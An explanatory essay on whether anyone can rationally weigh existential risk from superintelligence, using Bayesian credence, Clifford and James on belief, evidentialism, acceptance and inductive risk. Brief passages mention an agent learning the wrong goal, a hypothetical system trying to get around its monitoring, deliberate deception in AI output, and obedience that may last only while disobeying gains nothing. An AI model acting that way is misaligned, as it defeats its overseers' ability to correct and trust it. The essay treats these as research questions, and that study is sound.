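# Belief without direct evidence and the weighing of AI existential risk

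## The question and the terms it needs

Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. This definition closely follows one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey of expert opinion. No such system exists. The heads of OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies, still describe superintelligence as a future development in *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026. They already propose limits, however, on how capable it should become relative to people.

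Some researchers think that superintelligence would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, analyse an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming so powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If AI systems do become extremely powerful, their own goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Mitigation is any action meant to lower the risk, from safety research to a halt in development. Most mitigation takes at least time and money, so someone has to decide whether the reduction in risk is worth it.

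In September and October 2026, two writers took opposite views of a machine that no one had seen. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) wrote that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or even whether it is possible. Newport called the idea that AI systems will program their own far more capable successors a "rhetorical crutch". In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. If that figure is even roughly right, precautions are urgent.

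A stronger doubt than Newport's is that nothing can be said about the risks of such a machine. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a sceptic, Fearon, who asks how anyone can "constructively define something" that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. The paper replies that many leading experts, a good number of them independent of industry, have signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and that their warnings should be taken seriously. This does not fully answer Fearon, since the experts cannot observe superintelligence either.

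### The sceptical argument

The doubt becomes easier to examine as a series of steps:

1. No one has evidence about what superintelligence would do.
2. Belief without evidence is not rational.
3. Weighing a risk and its remedies rationally requires rational beliefs about their probability.
4. So no one can rationally weigh AI existential risk.

The first three steps are premises, and the conclusion follows from them as long as "evidence" and "belief" keep the same meaning throughout. This reconstruction captures a line of thought and need not match any one critic's whole view. The same is true of the reconstructions in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), where Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues rebuilt three other popular objections as numbered premises. The investor Marc Andreessen's version, as *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes it, adds that the claims of people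 worried about AI are unfalsifiable and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof.

Anyone who accepts the conclusion has to give up confident reassurance as well as confident alarm. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, called the claim that AI systems could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". But if the claim is speculative because there is no evidence either way, nobody has grounds to call it "very unlikely". Mitchell added that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, which is itself a prediction about how a machine no one has observed would behave.

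*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) faces a similar difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of AI catastrophe are too unreliable for governments to use, but they also hold that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, a claim they leave to a later essay to defend. A reader objected in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident about what raises it. The objection shows that the unreliability of forecasts, taken alone, gives no more reason to continue AI development than to halt it. It does not show that restrictions are wise, as the reader granted.

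### Three meanings of "no evidence"

Doctors use the same phrase, and Braithwaite (2020) complained in *EBM's Six Dangerous Words*, an essay on evidence-based medicine, that "there is no evidence to suggest" is "ambiguous while seeming precise". A doctor who uses it may mean that trials have proved a treatment useless, that the trials are inconclusive, or that nobody has run any. In the strictest sense, there is no evidence that looking both ways before crossing a street saves lives, because no one has formally tested it, but that would be an absurd reason to stop looking.

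Nobody has proved that superintelligence would be harmless, so in this debate "no evidence" has to mean something weaker than disproof. It may mean that there has been no direct observation. That is true but settles little, because people hold many well-founded beliefs about things no one has seen. Alexander (2021), in *The Phrase "No Evidence" Is A Red Flag For Bad Science Communication*, gives the example of King Henry VIII's spleen. Probably nobody ever examined it, yet nobody doubts that he had one, given what anatomists know about everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept this kind of inference for asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use these records, with some physics, to estimate how often a civilisation-ending impact should occur, though no one has ever observed one.

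A much stronger claim is that there is no evidence of any kind, meaning that nothing anyone has observed bears on the question. For example, no one has any evidence about whether the number of grains of sand on a particular beach is odd or even. To say the same of superintelligence, a sceptic would have to hold that the behaviour of existing AI systems and the incentives of the companies building them are irrelevant to it.

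The phrase may instead mean that the evidence is too weak to settle the matter. Michael Nielsen comes close to this view in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). He thinks the current arguments for and against the risk are both rather poor, mainly because the problem is so hard, but he still takes the risk seriously. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes mechanisms that researchers have observed in present systems from plausible extrapolations from those mechanisms, which are further from direct evidence, and existential outcomes, which are furthest from it.

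The sceptical argument looks stronger than it is when a reader switches between these meanings. If "no evidence" means no direct observation, the first premise is true, but the second would mean that no one should believe the king has a spleen. If it means no evidence of any kind, the second premise is plausible, but the first needs a separate defence. If it means evidence too weak to settle the matter, the first premise may well be right, but the second would have to rule out even a tentative opinion, and it is not obvious why it should.

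Narayanan and Kapoor offer a better version of the sceptical argument. They do not object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events, but they argue that a forecaster can justify a number to a doubter only from past cases or from a theory reliable enough to calculate with, and that neither exists for AI catastrophe. In their view, any estimate is therefore a guess, and a government that restricts people's freedom because of a guess cannot justify the restriction to them. This version hardly needs the premise about irrational belief and depends almost entirely on the third premise, about what a rational decision requires.

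### Credence and the force of evidence

A tentative opinion is only possible if opinions come in degrees. In ordinary speech, a person either believes that the train will come or does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* surveys the work of philosophers who instead use credences, which are degrees of confidence in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of these philosophers hold that credences should obey the laws of probability, so that a person's credences in a claim and in its denial add up to 1. By this rule, someone with a credence of 0.01 in catastrophe has a credence of 0.99 that there will be none, which is a firm opinion and not a way of abstaining from judgement.

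P(doom) is the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Irving's 50% is an example. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for calculating P(doom), and published estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

Two more terms describe how a credence ought to change. A prior is the credence a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. The likelihood ratio, which measures the force of that evidence, is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), an observation is evidence for a claim if and only if it is more probable given the claim than given its denial, so that the ratio is above 1. A ratio below 1 counts against the claim, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the credence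 unchanged. "No evidence of any kind" therefore means that every observation anyone has made has a likelihood ratio of 1. This is a strong assertion, since a single observation that is even slightly more or less probable in a world heading for catastrophe would refute it.

The rule for combining the two, Bayes' rule, is simplest when one works in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.01 is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The rule then runs:

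posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

where the posterior odds are the odds after the evidence has come in. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 99 that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. An experiment on a current AI system then gives a result that this person judges five times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Multiplying 1 to 99 by 5 gives 5 to 99. To turn the odds back into a probability, divide 5 by the sum of 5 and 99, which gives 5/104, or about 4.8%. The credence has nearly quintupled, and catastrophe is still improbable.

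A second result of the same strength, if it does not merely repeat the first, would bring the odds to 25 to 99, or about 20%. Reaching Irving's even odds from 1 to 99 would take a combined likelihood ratio of 99. Someone who began at even odds would be at 5 to 1, or about 83%, after the first experiment alone. These two people can agree on the strength of the evidence and still reach very different probabilities because they started with very different ones.

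Choosing the numbers is harder than doing the arithmetic. In medicine, researchers can estimate a likelihood ratio by counting patients with and without a disease. We can't count worlds with and without an AI catastrophe, so the likelihood ratio of 5 in the example is a judgement, as were the odds of 1 to 99.

A medical example also shows that strong evidence can leave a conclusion improbable. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, course notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, consider Marfan syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue that affects about one person in 15,000. In their illustrative numbers, certain eye problems are ten times as common among people with the syndrome as among people without it, and an unusual ability to wrap a hand around the other wrist is nine times as common. If the two signs are independent within each group, having both multiplies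 the odds of the syndrome by 90, but its probability is only about 0.6%. Orloff and Bloom think further testing might still be worthwhile, because the complications can be fatal.

### Expected value

Their reason involves what is at stake as well as what is likely, and expected value combines the two. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying it means staying dry but encumbered, whatever the weather, which the walker values at 5. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not.

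- Take the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leave it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So the walker should take the umbrella. Now suppose the walker minds the rain less and also values the fine day less, with values of 4 for staying dry but carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for staying dry without it. Taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it, even though the forecast and the walker's ranking of the outcomes have not changed. People who agree about the probability of an AI catastrophe could likewise disagree about mitigation, because they differ over how bad the loss would be or how much good they would give up to avoid it.

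The example bears on the third premise of the sceptical argument in another way, because it shows that a rational choice can be made without knowing an exact probability. With the first set of values, taking the umbrella is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above 50%, so the walker does not need to know that it is 60%. The choice still requires some reason to think that the probability is above or below the threshold. The sceptic disputes, in large part, whether anyone has such a reason in the case of superintelligence.

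### Why the case is hard to test

Insurers can check their estimates against the number of cars that crash, but researchers have no comparable way to check estimates of AI existential risk. They cannot experiment on a system that does not exist, and if a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to study its causes or score the forecasts that predicted it. A forecast about the end of the century cannot be checked until long after the decisions it should inform.

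Nielsen adds three obstacles to making the case for the danger. The most convincing case would be a detailed, workable recipe for extinction, which no responsible person would publish. A strong enough warning may also lead people to prevent the disaster that would have confirmed it. And any route to catastrophe that people can already describe in full does not, by definition, require superhuman intelligence. Nielsen points out that these obstacles would exist whether the worry was sound or baseless. The lack of a detailed scenario is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a meteor strike, where nothing stops people from describing the danger in detail.

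The two sides disagree less about timing than their conclusions suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that "by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late", much the same worry as in the title of Irving's essay. They answer that governments have to set priorities and do not spend much effort on the risk of alien invasion either. The comparison holds only if the evidence about AI is as thin as the evidence about aliens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that researchers can at least study some of the intermediate steps without ever seeing the endpoint. They can test whether an existing system has a dangerous capability and, separately, whether it tends to use that capability harmfully, though neither test can establish that the later steps would follow.

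## Whether it can be rational to believe beyond the evidence

The second premise of the sceptical argument is that belief without evidence is not rational. Its best-known defence is *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), in which the English mathematician William Clifford described a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship had often needed repairs, and the owner had heard doubts about whether it was seaworthy, but an overhaul would have been expensive. He trusted in Providence, told himself that the ship had come safely through many voyages, and came to sincerely believe it was sound. It sank in mid-ocean, and he collected the insurance money.

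Clifford held the owner guilty of the deaths. The owner's sincerity was no excuse, because he had reached his belief by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford then changed the ending so that the ship arrives safely, and found the owner just as guilty. For Clifford, guilt depended on whether the evidence the owner had at the time gave him a right to his belief, and the ship's safe arrival could not change that. He concluded that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

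A second, less famous story in the essay is equally relevant to AI. On an island, agitators accuse the followers of a minority religion of stealing children to teach them its doctrines. A commission finds the accused innocent, which the agitators could easily have learned for themselves. They were as sincere as the shipowner and had no more right to their belief. Clifford's principle therefore applies as much to a campaigner who has decided without investigating that a company's AI systems will kill everyone as to an executive who has decided without investigating that they are safe.

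Clifford faulted the owner for believing that the ship was sound, as well as for letting her sail. The owner could have felt certain and still had her inspected, and Clifford agreed that people have a duty to check however sure they feel. But he doubted that they could keep their beliefs from affecting their actions, because someone who is already convinced, or wants to be, does not investigate as fairly as someone in doubt.

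The rest of the essay is milder than its famous sentence. Clifford thought it could be "our duty to act upon probabilities" even when the evidence does not justify belief, because acting and watching the results may provide evidence that justifies belief later. He also pointed out that every belief goes beyond experience once it guides action. A burnt child who avoids the fire assumes that today's fire is like yesterday's. Scientists who infer from lines in the sun's spectrum that it contains hydrogen assume that hot matter behaves there as it does in a laboratory. So a sceptic cannot cite Clifford against all belief about things no one has observed. The sceptic can still follow Clifford in asking how closely the unknown thing resembles known ones, which is hard to answer for superintelligence. Clifford's advice to act and learn from the results is also less reassuring when the first bad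 result might leave no survivors.

### James's exception

The American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), replied that Clifford had conflated two duties, to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false. Someone who believes nothing fulfils only the second. Clifford put avoiding error above everything else, which James considered a preference that no evidence had established. James compared him to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

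James allowed belief beyond the evidence only when a choice between hypotheses meets four conditions. Both hypotheses must be live, meaning that they strike the person as real possibilities. The choice must be forced, so that the person cannot avoid making it. It must be momentous, with a unique opportunity, high stakes and no way to reverse the decision. And it must be one that "cannot by its nature be decided on intellectual grounds". When all four hold, James thought, a person not only may but must decide by their hopes and fears, since leaving the question open is also a decision and carries the same risk of missing the truth. He had mainly religious faith in mind.

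The obvious AI case to test is a decision about whether to halt the development of more capable systems.

Whether the hypotheses are live depends on who is choosing. Catastrophe is a live possibility for Irving, who gives it about 50%, and much less so for Newport, who calls superintelligence a fairy tale. James noticed that people who find a hypothesis dead tend to say it lacks sufficient evidence when they really think the evidence against it is decisive. He suspected Clifford of doing this with Christianity. Some people who say there is no evidence of AI risk may likewise mean that they are sure there is no risk, in which case they need to argue for that claim.

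The policy choice is certainly forced. Princeton University's course notes on James's essay, also titled *The Will to Believe*, point out that a choice between doing something now and not doing it now is always forced, because declining is in effect choosing not to do it. But a minister who has to decide today whether to support a halt does not also have to decide today whether to believe that superintelligence would destroy humanity. James thought religion was different because believing brings a benefit that the undecided person loses. A safety measure protects people whether or not those who paid for it believed the danger was real.

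Of James's conditions, AI policy comes closest to meeting the requirement that a choice be momentous, because the stakes are very high and extinction would be irreversible. A halt to AI development looks easier to reverse, since a government can lift it, but people who want faster progress can answer that lifting it would not bring back patients who died waiting for a cure.

The last condition, James's requirement that evidence be unable to settle the choice, is the most doubtful. Present evidence does not settle what superintelligence would do, but evidence can settle what to do without settling what is true. For example, a 60% chance of rain can be enough reason to take an umbrella. On questions about nature, James himself recommended waiting for the evidence, because the facts do not depend on what anyone thinks of them.

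The outcome of AI development does depend partly on what people think, and here James has a better argument. He wrote that a few bandits can rob a whole train because each passenger expects that anyone who resists will be shot before the others join in. If the passengers believed that they would all rise together, they would, and nobody would try to rob trains. An international halt might depend in the same way on each government's confidence that the others will keep to it. But confidence can also be self-defeating, since developers who feel sure that their system will be harmless may skip the tests that would have made it so. The train example supports trust between people whose cooperation depends on it, but not faith that a machine will behave well.

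Even if AI policy met every condition, James's permission would not help anyone choose a policy. He asked what proof there was that "dupery through hope is so much worse than dupery through fear". His permission lets an optimist who hopes that AI will cure diseases believe that it will be safe, but it equally lets a pessimist believe that it will be fatal. James accepted this result gladly in religion, where he wanted people to respect one another's freedom to believe differently, but a government has to choose one policy for everyone. James also defended a right to believe "at our own risk", and the risk of a wrong belief about superintelligence would fall mostly on other people, as it did with the emigrants on the ship.

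### What to believe when evidence is thin

James's side of the argument is still the minority one. Evidentialism is the view that one should believe only what one's evidence supports, and only as far as the evidence supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) calls it "far and away the dominant ethic of belief" among modern philosophers. Many modern philosophers would therefore agree with a sceptic about AI risk who relies on the second premise, but evidentialists do not draw the conclusion that the sceptic needs.

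Feldman and Conee's *Evidentialism* (1985) gave the view its standard modern form. An attitude towards a claim is justified for a person at a given time if and only if it fits the evidence the person has then. The possible attitudes are belief, disbelief and suspension of judgement. Their example of a claim on which to suspend judgement is that the number of ducks in existence is even, since disbelief would be as unjustified as belief. A person with no evidence at all about superintelligence would be in the same position.

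Evidence is seldom as evenly balanced as in the duck example. In *Some Virtues of Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (2005) hold that even modest overall support is enough to justify belief, though knowledge requires support beyond reasonable doubt. Other evidentialists require more decisive support for belief. The disagreement matters less if belief comes in degrees, because then, as Feldman and Conee add in a note, the justified degree is the one that matches the strength of the evidence. On this version, someone with thin evidence may still hold an opinion, but not a strong one unless they already had good reason for it.

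Suspending judgement about AI catastrophe also doesn't commit anyone to a credence of 50%. That figure suits the duck example because we have no more reason to expect an even number than an odd one. There is no obvious symmetry of this kind between catastrophe and its absence, so an undecided person may reasonably choose a lower or higher number, or decline to give a single number.

Feldman and Conee's view is more lenient than Clifford's in one respect. They discuss a vain young physicist, invented by the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, who is so taken with his own theory that he does not hear a colleague's devastating objection. Kornblith thinks that the physicist's belief is no longer justified. Feldman and Conee reply that if he really failed to notice the objection, his evidence has not changed, so his belief is as justified as before, whatever this says about his character. By that standard,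 the head of an AI company who had seen only favourable test results might be justified in believing that its systems were safe, even if nobody at the company had looked very hard for problems. But if the executive knows that nobody looked hard, that knowledge is also evidence and weakens the case for safety. Clifford would add that the executive should have ordered better tests. The duty to inquire is the more useful half of Clifford's essay here, because much of the useful evidence about AI risk has yet to be gathered.

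### Why suspending judgement does not suspend action

A person can remain undecided about superintelligence for a lifetime, but a government that puts off deciding whether companies may build it allows them to in the meantime. Blaise Pascal made a similar point about belief in God in his seventeenth-century *Pensées*. An imaginary opponent argues that the right course is not to bet, since reason cannot decide whether God exists, and Pascal answers, "You must wager. It is not optional."

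A recent dispute over AI followed the same pattern. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on a forum for people interested in effective charity, treats existential risk from AI as an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. It asks for the kind of evidence that supports evidence-based policy, meaning sound studies that other researchers have scrutinised and replicated. A commenter objected that keeping the status quo is also a decision, and that if there is no rigorous evidence about AI, deciding to do nothing about it is not evidence-based either. The author replied that donors can spend the money on another cause where the evidence of benefit is good, so the real choice is between acting without evidence and acting with it.

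This is a fair reply for a donor with a fixed budget. But as the commenter answered, even in that case, rigorous evidence about one cause is not rigorous evidence that it does more good than the other, since the comparison also depends on the uncertain cause. The reply also doesn't apply to a regulator deciding whether a company may release a new system. A donor can fund malaria nets instead, but the regulator has to allow or prevent the release with whatever evidence there is.

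### Believing something because it pays

Pascal's argument is also the classic example of a practical reason for belief. An evidential reason for believing a claim bears on whether the claim is true, whereas a practical reason bears on whether believing it would do some good. The two can conflict. Feldman and Conee describe a woman, Sally, who has fairly good evidence that her husband is seeing someone else. If she came to believe it, her behaviour would end a marriage she would be better off keeping. They think her evidence justifies at least some measure of belief, but that for her own good she ought not to have that belief. Bradley (2023), in *Reasons for Belief in Context*, explains such conflicts by treating every "ought" as relative to a goal, so what Sally ought to believe depends on whether the goal is truth or her welfare.

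Pascal argued, without offering new evidence for God, that it is in our interest to believe. If God exists, the believer gains an infinity of happy life, and if God does not exist, the believer loses little or nothing. Jackson notes in *Pascal's Wager for Christianity* that the argument concludes that one ought to believe in God or bet on God, not that God exists. When Pascal's imagined opponent complains that he cannot believe on command, Pascal advises him to behave as believers do, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief follows.

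Critics sometimes call concern about AI a Pascal's wager. If they mean that advocates of caution want people to believe in a catastrophe because the belief would be useful, the comparison is wrong in most cases. Mitigation does not require the belief. A hospital that tests its emergency generator every month does not believe that the power will fail tonight. Its managers think a failure unlikely, say 1 in 1,000 on a given night, and they also know that patients on ventilators would die in one. Nobody has to talk them into expecting a blackout, and they would be worse managers if someone did. In the same way a person with a credence of 0.02 in AI catastrophe can support research on preventing it and go on thinking that it will probably not happen. (Critics may mean something else, that enormous stakes should not be allowed to outweigh tiny probabilities. That is an objection to calculating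 with expected value, and it has nothing to do with forming beliefs for profit.)

Still, Clifford's warning applies to the temptation to hold a belief about AI risk because it is useful. A campaigner may find that people who are certain of catastrophe work harder than people who give it a 2% chance. An investor may find that confidence in a safe outcome helps to raise money. Like the shipowner, both have a practical reason to believe more than the evidence supports, but neither reason bears on how great the danger is.

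### Acceptance

The hospital managers act directly on a low credence. It is often simpler to treat a claim as true for the purposes of a decision, whether or not one believes it, which philosophers call acceptance. L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished acceptance from belief in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In his account, belief is a disposition to feel that a claim is true, which a person cannot directly control. Acceptance is a policy of using the claim as a premise, and a person can decide to adopt it.

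Suppose an engineer is designing a bridge to last fifty years. The worst flood she has to allow for has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any given year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood in the bridge's lifetime is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. She believes the bridge will never face this flood, but when designing it she assumes the flood will come and calculates the deck height and foundation depth accordingly. When a friend asks whether to buy a house by the river, she uses the probabilities instead.

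This last detail illustrates the argument in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (Bratman, 1992) that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another. Belief does not normally work like this, because evidence for a flood is no stronger in the office than at home. Bratman also distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition and from pretence. The engineer will pour concrete on the basis of what she accepts, rather than just playing a game or exploring what would happen if there were a flood.

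An AI laboratory can do the same. When its security team designs monitoring for a new system, the team can accept that the system will try to get around it, even if everyone on the team thinks this improbable. The team can drop that premise when deciding whether to let the system help with spreadsheets. Evidentialism doesn't forbid this, because it is a view about belief rather than acceptance.

But acceptance does not remove the need for credences. The engineer designs for the flood and not for a meteorite, and she can explain why only by saying roughly how likely each is and what it would cost to prepare for it. If one person accepts that superintelligence will be hostile and another accepts that a delay will cause millions of deaths, neither can justify planning for their premise without some view of how likely it is.

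### How much evidence is enough

Other people besides engineers let how bad a mistake would be affect what they take as given. The Stanford entry on the ethics of belief gives the example of a military pilot identifying a target in a residential area. Most people would demand much better evidence from the pilot than from someone who believes there is still milk in the fridge. Philosophers of science call this idea the argument from inductive risk, after the risk of error in going from limited evidence to a conclusion. Richard Rudner gave its classic statement in 1953. No amount of evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner thought that a scientist should want far more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose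 of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

A little algebra makes the dependence exact. Suppose that a regulator has to decide whether to declare an AI system safe, and that its credence that the system is safe is p. Let L be the loss from declaring an unsafe system safe, and M the loss from refusing to declare a safe one safe, with no loss if the decision is right. The expected loss from declaring is (1 − p) × L and the expected loss from refusing is p × M. Declaring has the smaller expected loss when

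p > L / (L + M)

If wrongly declaring the system safe and wrongly declining to do so are equally bad, the regulator should declare it safe at any credence above 0.5. If wrongly declaring it safe is 99 times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.99. A regulator with a credence of 0.95 should therefore declare the system safe in the first case but not in the second, even though the evidence is the same. The rule can also favour release, since someone who thinks delay does more harm than a faulty release will get a threshold below 0.5. It therefore doesn't have the bias towards caution that people often attribute to the precautionary principle.

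The forum post that asks for extraordinary evidence seems to rely on something similar. Its author does not object to governments preparing for hypothetical AI threats as part of general crisis planning, since this costs little, and wants more evidence only for drastic measures. This position is sensible, but it concerns the consequences of being wrong and does not show that believing in the risk would be irrational.

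If values help decide which claims scientists accept, as Rudner argued, they might also help decide how probable scientists think those claims are, and then nobody could offer a probability of catastrophe as a neutral input to policy. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all, but should report how probable they are and let other people weigh the consequences by their own values. For example, the same vaccine might go to children or to animals, and a single probability that it is safe can inform both decisions even though no single verdict would suit both. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has accepted, again on incomplete evidence, the claim that 0.95 is the right figure.

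Jeffrey has the stronger argument in this exchange about what a credence is. Someone can be 95% sure that a train will come without first accepting a theory about the number 95. Psychologists sometimes suggest that the evidence people require before they believe something varies with the expected harm of being wrong, but Lynch (2022), in *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction*, argues that this theory very probably describes acceptance, not belief. If so, high stakes change what people are prepared to act on but may not change how likely they think it is.

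In 2000, Heather Douglas identified a harder problem for Jeffrey in the work scientists do before they have any probability to report. Pathologists had examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and the pathologists had to decide how to classify them. Counting borderline cases as tumours raises more false alarms, while not counting them misses more real cancers. Researchers who read an AI system's output for signs of deliberate deception face the same choice with ambiguous cases, and their decisions affect the count on which other people base their credences.

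So a reported probability of AI catastrophe probably depends partly on values. This is a reason to publish the borderline cases separately, so that readers with different priorities can count them differently. It does not justify raising the estimate because the disaster would be large, or lowering it because the profits would be. A catastrophe is not more likely because it would be worse, and anyone who raises its probability for that reason will count the harm twice when they multiply the probability by the harm.

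### What survives of the second premise

The second premise is sound if it is about confident belief. Nobody should be sure that superintelligence will destroy humanity, or that it will not, when the evidence supports neither conclusion strongly, and James's exception does not cover either belief. The premise is much weaker against a credence of 0.05, which a person can hold without believing that the catastrophe will happen, and weaker still against acceptance, which does not require belief. But a credence also has to fit the evidence. A sceptic can therefore give up the claim that belief needs strong evidence and still object that nothing anyone has observed makes 0.05 a better fit than 0.5 or 0.0005. That objection depends on the first premise, about what evidence there is.

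## What counts as evidence about superintelligence

The first premise of the sceptical argument is that no one has evidence about what superintelligence would do. Whether an observation is evidence depends on which hypotheses one is comparing. A boot print under a broken window is more probable if a burglar broke it than if a hailstorm did, so it is evidence for a burglar, but it doesn't help determine which of two brothers with identical boots was the burglar. Anyone who asks whether there is evidence for a claim therefore has to name the alternative they are comparing it with, which people who argue about AI risk often fail to do.

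Nobody has seen superintelligence. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) consider what evidence remains as a system becomes harder to examine. They use "epistemic access" to mean the ways someone can evaluate a claim in time for a decision. Access depends on whether the system exists and whether people can observe and test it. As access shrinks, the type of evidence changes. The table summarizes their four cases and adds an example of each.

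| The system | Example | Where evidence comes from | What people can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exists, and engineers can test it directly | A lift cable | Measurements of the system itself | The answer |
| Exists, but is too complex to test fully | A chatbot now in use | Partial tests, similar systems, experience in use | Part of the answer |
| Does not exist, but is of a known kind | A new reactor of a familiar type | Predecessors, components, mature theory | Whether the argument fits precedent and theory |
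| Is unprecedented in kind | Superintelligence | Analogy, past transitions, theoretical argument | The quality of the reasoning |

Barrett and colleagues describe the evidence in the last row as "weak and contested chains, but not absent". The chains are weak partly because there are more steps between the evidence and the conclusion, and a critic can dispute each step. The evidence also supports the conclusion only indirectly, by supporting a theory that implies it. This is a substantial concession to the sceptic, because nobody can check the answer itself before superintelligence exists.

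Someone who expects superintelligence to be a stronger version of today's chatbots would move it from the last row to the row above, with the reactor. Regulators routinely license machines like the reactor before anyone has built them.

### The kinds of evidence on offer

The most direct evidence comes from the behaviour of present systems. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI agent on a video game in which the coin it had to collect always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the far end. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only under the conditions of its training. This result is more probable if training easily instils the wrong goal than if it reliably instils the right one. But the agent was tiny, and as Barrett and colleagues note, researchers dispute whether the result extends to large language models, the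 systems behind chatbots. Good behaviour in present systems can also be falsely reassuring. If a system is too weak to gain anything by disobeying, its obedience is little evidence of what it would do if it could gain.

Trends in AI capability are evidence about whether anyone could build superintelligence, but much weaker evidence about how it would behave. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a task that would take people weeks. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) had earlier argued that progress was slowing. It reported that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly research and development spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

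A trend can mislead because of how people measure it. No one can score above 100% on a multiple-choice test, so gains have to shrink as scores approach the top, whether or not AI progress is slowing. El Louadi also pointed out that no AI system had ever sustained its own improvement without human direction. That argument has since weakened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the AI company Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Believers in rapid progress can also misread a trend, by assuming that it will continue indefinitely when it may level off, as a child's growth does.

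Analogies are harder to assess, because each side can choose its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, who lead a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, compare AI training to evolution in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Evolution selected humans for reproducing, but they ended up enjoying ice cream, which would have been hard to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar mismatch from gradient descent, the procedure that trains an AI system by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its score.

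Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that evolution can only adjust the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network, so they think it resembles learning more than evolution. They argue that "You do get what you train for", much as a child raised where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too.

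Gradient descent does give developers finer control than evolution had. But Langosco and colleagues had the same control over their agent, and it still learned the wrong goal. The example of lending is also less reassuring than it looks, because medieval merchants grew up in societies that condemned interest, and some of them still devised contracts that paid it under other names.

Another popular analogy is with earlier technologies such as cars and aeroplanes, which became safer because engineers watched them fail and improved the next version. Yudkowsky and Soares object that people will get only one try with superintelligence, because a system strong enough to kill everyone leaves nobody to improve the next version. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is a long continuum between a powerless system and an all-powerful one. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, since nobody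 could easily shut it down and it could not easily take over the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through the same range, and that people will see problems and correct them on the way.

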